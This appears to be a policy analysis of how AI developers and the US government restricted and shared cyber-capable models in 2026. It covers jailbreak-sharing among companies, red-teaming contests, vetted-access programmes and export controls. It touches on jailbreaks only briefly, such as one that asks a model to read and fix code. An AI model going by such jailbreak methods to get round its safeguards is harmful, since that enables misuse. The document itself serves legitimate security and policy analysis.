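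According to the same forum post, OpenAI had rewarded only six safety flaws, and the average recent payment was $250, the minimum. The writer thought this was most likely because the systems were already fairly robust, but also suggested that too few people knew about the programme or that OpenAI interpreted its rules narrowly. Six payments are too few to distinguish between these explanations, but a count of rejected reports, with the reasons for rejection, would help.

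Third parties now offer rewards too, as Brundage and colleagues had suggested, although the main example is a business. In October 2026, Gray Swan, the security company that Fredrikson co-founded and runs, relaunched its public red-teaming contest with $300,000 in prizes for breaking the safeguards on leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A contest open to the public also reduces the risk that everyone tests the same way.

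### Warnings between companies

The 2018 report used the Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) as a rough model for selective sharing, but in its version members would share hazardous AI capabilities. The version AI companies adopted first is closer to the original ISACs, because members mostly exchange information about dangers.

The 2020 report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* explained why companies would hesitate to disclose AI incidents. A company that does so suffers the embarrassment alone, but all its competitors can learn from the incident. The report suggested that a neutral organisation could collect these disclosures in confidence and remove the names. It also warned that competitors who exchange commercial secrets may break antitrust law.

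The Frontier Model Forum now plays something like this role. As of June 2026, its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and worrying capabilities, such as skill at hacking or designing biological weapons. Sharing is voluntary. The agreement concerns major risks to public safety and national security, so a biased hiring program would probably fall outside it.

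A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update gives no figures and no example of a harm that the sharing prevented. Publishing working jailbreaks would defeat the purpose, but the Forum could publish the number of warnings and how quickly members acted on them.

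Membership is the more serious limit. No Chinese developer is a member, although Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models and a flaw may affect their models too. A university researcher also cannot use the agreement to reach all six companies. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies.

The members also have commercial reasons to cooperate. According to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that trained models on the three companies' outputs. Sharing this information fits the agreement because copying can spread dangerous abilities, but this is also the subject on which the companies' profits are hardest to separate from public safety.

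### The US government's sharing centre

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber office. Such a centre could extend beyond six AI developers to the power companies and banks that use their models.

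The new AI information-sharing centre has been slow to appear. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, already had a playbook for voluntarily reporting incidents and flaws in AI systems, released in January 2025 (CISA, 2025). But in February 2026 a senior CISA official, Nick Andersen, described the centre as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be ready, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

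The government then moved faster on a different problem, flaws in software. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days (Federal Register, 2026). AI developers and operators of essential services would use it to coordinate their searches for flaws and decide which to repair first. The White House announced the group in mid-July. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), it includes developers of open models, but officials did not name them.

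The clearinghouse handles flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, which vendors can patch. The AI-ISAC was meant to share information about threats to AI security more broadly. A jailbreak that affects five companies' models would not obviously belong in the clearinghouse, so the Frontier Model Forum remains the more natural place to send it.

CISA's part in this work has become uncertain. The June order directed the Treasury to consult the agency, but by November public discussion of the White House's AI task force left CISA out. Experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators.

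On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Such reporting relies partly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was close to expiring. The act shields companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share threat information. In May the Frontier Model Forum (2026) had asked for clearer legal protection for companies that share information about AI risks, but those companies would have less protection if Congress let the act lapse.

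## The strongest models limited to approved users in 2026

Brundage and colleagues suggested selective sharing for research that uses AI to attack software. In April 2026, Anthropic applied the idea to a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to about 50 organisations and kept from the public. By the end of September, OpenAI and Google had also limited strong models to users they had vetted, and US officials had begun approving some users themselves.

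Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jack Clark, who also works there, co-wrote the 2018 report. That is the documented link between the report and these restrictions. Anthropic's announcements about Mythos do not cite the report, and neither do OpenAI's announcements of its own restricted models or the presidential order that set up government reviews.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

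Anthropic shared Mythos through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among its launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

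Mythos was a general-purpose model. It was good at finding flaws because it was good at understanding and changing complicated programs of any kind. The restriction went further than the 2018 example because it also kept Mythos from people who wanted it for ordinary programming.

Anthropic wrote in its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it was withholding Mythos because no company had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. It said other developers would soon have similar models, and it wanted the makers of important software to find and repair flaws in it first.

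On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them such an attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, much as the 2018 report had suggested.

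Within days, the public got a version of the model called Fable 5. It had the same abilities as the new Mythos 5, which was to be limited to Glasswing partners, but with extra safeguards. Fable 5 passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

Anthropic had written on 2 June that nobody yet had safeguards both strong and precise enough for a general release. Fable 5's safeguards seem to be strong but imprecise. Anthropic reported that many users found them too broad, as one would expect from a filter that blocks a whole subject.

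### OpenAI's checks on individual users

OpenAI opened access to far more people. It started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February, and on 14 April announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Once applicants prove their identity, the model refuses fewer of their security requests. Those willing to go through further checks can ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the publicly available GPT-5.4 that OpenAI trained to be more permissive. It can, for example, examine a compiled program for flaws without the source code.

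Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's approach as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets their most sensitive abilities. Anthropic had withheld its whole model from the public and chosen which organisations could use it by how much damage an attack on them could do. OpenAI kept its ordinary model available to everyone and restricted only the permissive version.

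OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for the broader approach. OpenAI wanted objective criteria and automated checks because it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

An identity check confirms who people are but not what they intend, so a dishonest employee of a real security firm might pass. OpenAI therefore also monitors how people use the models, and it may limit access for customers whose activity it cannot see, such as those who reach the models through another company's platform. A small group like Glasswing's is easier to supervise, but it leaves out most people who defend computers for a living.

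### The June executive order

On 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an order that gave the government a part in these decisions. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to set up a review within 60 days. It works in three steps:

- Officials test a model's hacking ability with classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
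- The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government together select the partners who get it early.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence for releasing a model. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as some press reports said, so the public could wait much longer.

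The order adopts the basic arrangement of selective sharing, and officials help choose the members. It does not define what makes a partner trustworthy. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

### The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government moved from requests to an order. A Commerce Department letter forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

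The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* noted, and most of what outsiders know about its reasons comes from Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that consisted mainly of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. It had watched a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

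Anthropic thought that probably no developer could prevent every jailbreak, and it did not claim to have done so with Fable 5. It had aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult and to catch them quickly. It argued that if a single narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the controls, letting Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", including their foreign employees, and letting Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reported that Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

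The public explanation for the reversal was vague. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Three days before the controls ended, Wingrove and Metz wrote that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy officials. Other developers could have learned little from the episode about how to avoid the same controls.

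### GPT-5.6 Sol and the government's list

OpenAI announced its next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the day the department partly relaxed its controls. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave the model only to a small group of partners. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 partners and that the company had not named them.

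OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with government officials, but The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer. Nobody published the criteria for access, so a company that was left out had no way to find out why.

OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the model did not reach "Critical", the top level on the company's scale of hacking ability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack, but did not build a complete attack by itself. OpenAI still thought a gradual release was sensible, because tests cannot cover every way people might combine a model with other tools.

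OpenAI expected to release Sol generally "in the coming weeks" but did not name a test that the model had to pass first. It wrote that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the users, companies, defenders and foreign partners who need them. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a wider release while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for later models.

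### Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's November pause

Google opened its own programme for defenders, Fairwind, on 3 September with a small security model. By the end of the month, more than 650 organisations had joined. On 30 September, Google limited its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, to Fairwind members and its own staff (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). Both groups got a version without the usual restrictions on hacking. Google was taking part in the government's voluntary process and said it was still strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development.

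Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that Google planned to extend access first to paying API customers and subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan, but had not given a date. At that stage, users would qualify by paying instead of being vetted. That makes sense if the safeguards are ready by then, though the order of access is commercial and has little to do with security.

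On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Amodei's essay on the decision, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes ending the pause conditional on better filters against misuse. Anthropic itself will judge when they are good enough. During the pause, it can still give a new model to selected partners, as it did in April.

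Some headline writers confused this pause with a separate decision to delay training the next model by at least six weeks. Amodei might extend that delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January, according to Johnson's (2026) *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

| Model and start of restriction | Who chose the users | Criteria | How long, and what ended it |
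|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Damage that an attack on the organisation's software could do; good security | About two months, until Fable 5 offered the public a safeguarded version |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, April | OpenAI | Proof of identity and of work in defence | Open-ended |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Commerce Department | No foreign nationals; from 26 June, approved US organisations for Mythos 5 only | 18 days, until the department withdrew its order |
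| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | OpenAI and the government | None published | OpenAI expected a few weeks |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Google | Membership of its programme for vetted defenders | No end date at launch |
| New Anthropic models, 30 November | Anthropic | General release paused | Until Anthropic's misuse filters improve |

### Did defenders use the head start?

Defenders used Mythos Preview to find software flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that increase may come from greater effort, but a tenfold difference at the same organisation is good evidence that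 the model itself helped.

Repair was much slower, at least in open-source software. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and published detailed figures.

| High or critical flaws in open-source projects, to 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
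| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About one in seven of the reported flaws had a patch. The share was lower across flaws of all severities combined. Openwall (2026), a security group, quoted Anthropic's dashboard as showing 97 patches and 1,596 reports to 281 projects.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discovery of the vulnerabilities but found it strange that almost nobody had patched them, and he was suspicious of the data. He considered Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem because readers had to take the company's word.

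Anthropic had offered three explanations for the low number. Most maintainers were still within the 90 days that the company allows before it publishes a flaw, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overwhelmed. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, often volunteers, had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The company had another 827 confirmed flaws still to report.

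These explanations are plausible, and secrecy about unpatched flaws is normal practice. But the first explanation applied only until the 90 days had passed. After that, a low rate of repair would have been much harder to excuse. The May figures show that discovery far outpaced repair in the first weeks, which is the backlog that *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* models. They are too early to show how many flaws maintainers eventually fixed.

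Companies that owned the code patched flaws faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security product based on Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributed the speed mainly to businesses repairing their own software. OpenAI reported in April that its security tool had contributed to fixes for over 3,000 high or critical flaws. Much of the useful repair work therefore did not need a restricted model. For the flaws that maintainers could not get to, extra engineers would probably have helped more than a better model.

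It is also uncertain how long the partners had Mythos-level abilities to themselves. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. Just over three weeks later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests turning known flaws into attacks, while writing about a third as much text. OpenAI restricted its model too, so criminals did not get it immediately. But the head start depended on every developer at that level restricting its models, just as the staged release of GPT-2 had depended on other developers holding back.

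### Who was left out

Glasswing's first partners, which included several of the world's richest companies, got a powerful tool that smaller competitors could not buy. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security services, were members of both Glasswing and Fairwind. A small security firm that loses a contract to one of them has some reason to call this favouritism.

Anthropic answers that a repair to widely used software protects everyone who uses it. If Apple fixes a flaw in its phones, their owners do not need access to Mythos. This is a strong argument for the choice of partners as long as they use the model on their own products. It is weaker for a hospital that runs old software its supplier no longer updates, or for a bank that wrote its own payment system, because nobody else will search those systems for flaws. Anthropic accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations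 would eventually need such tools.

A developer that restricts a model can still use it. Thousands of Google employees were using Argon while the public waited, and much of their work had little to do with stopping attacks, such as rewriting old code and freeing more than 300 tebibytes of wasted memory in Google's data centres. The 2018 report raised the concern that central access would give providers more power. Restricting a general-purpose model to its developer and a few hundred partners adds to their commercial power, because everyone else has to compete using a weaker model.

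Foreign users were affected most in June. The Commerce Department's order treated a Canadian office worker the same as a hacker working for a hostile state. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, mentions a customer with employees in Canada that sued to overturn the order. The first partners to regain access to Mythos 5 were all US organisations, although Anthropic had just extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries. Software flaws can affect users in many countries, so a German engineer who maintains a program used in American power stations also helps defend the United States.

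Officials could reply that they had to act quickly against a danger from foreign intelligence services, and that they could apply a rule based on nationality immediately. Mayer Brown's lawyers agreed that the reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for that concern, but they knew of no precedent for applying such a rule to every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

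### Government approval

The Commerce Department based its order on export law, which Brundage and colleagues had warned against applying to AI as it had been applied to encryption. Mayer Brown's analysis suggests their caution was justified. As far as the firm's lawyers could tell, the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as a controlled technology. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. Congress was still considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access. If the new reading holds, export controls could apply to almost any company that sells AI services to foreigners.

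Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in his industry believed the action had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing, and found that the model posed no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones.

The department's supporters were right that a danger shared by several public models may be a reason to restrict more of them, and Stamos's argument does not fully rebut this. But the government would then need a rule that applied to all of them, and in June it acted against one company by letter. That company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk in March after the two disagreed about limits on military use. No public evidence shows that the dispute led to the order, but the possibility can't be ruled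 out because the letter was secret and stated no standard.

Anthropic and OpenAI both objected to how officials had acted, but wanted different things. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei went further in November and proposed compulsory tests by government agencies or by organisations they license. OpenAI wanted a repeatable process that would not normally keep models from the public.

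The worst feature of the June episode was that nobody outside the talks could tell what the rules were, and a published legal standard would deal with that. Officials could still favour friendly companies, but a court could compare their decisions with the standard. The executive order's voluntary process offers less protection than it seems to. OpenAI agreed to a "request" two weeks after the government had forced its competitor to shut down two models, and a company in that position may not feel free to refuse.

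### Were the warnings marketing?

Warning that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises it, as OpenAI's critics had complained about GPT-2. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Amodei for the alarm in Washington. Sacks said on a podcast that Amodei had come to the capital in April and in effect said he had built a cyber weapon, though Sacks conceded that there was "some truth to it".

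The evidence that Mythos is dangerous is much stronger than it was for GPT-2. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks. About 90% of the sampled open-source flaws were confirmed as real, with outside firms doing most of the checking. Mozilla's access to the model led to 271 repairs. These results rule out the idea that Anthropic invented the danger, though they don't prove that withholding the model was the right decision.

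A real danger and a commercial benefit can exist together. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose on the news of the November pause. Investors may have admired the caution or concluded that a short pause would cost little. The rise doesn't establish Amodei's motives, but it weakens the argument that a company must be sincere because restraint is expensive.

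Anthropic could settle part of this dispute with records it already holds. In May it promised that, once most users had installed the patches, it would publish much more about the flaws Mythos Preview had found. A full list of the flaws, showing when each maintainer received a report and when the flaw was fixed, would let Schneier and others judge how much the head start achieved.
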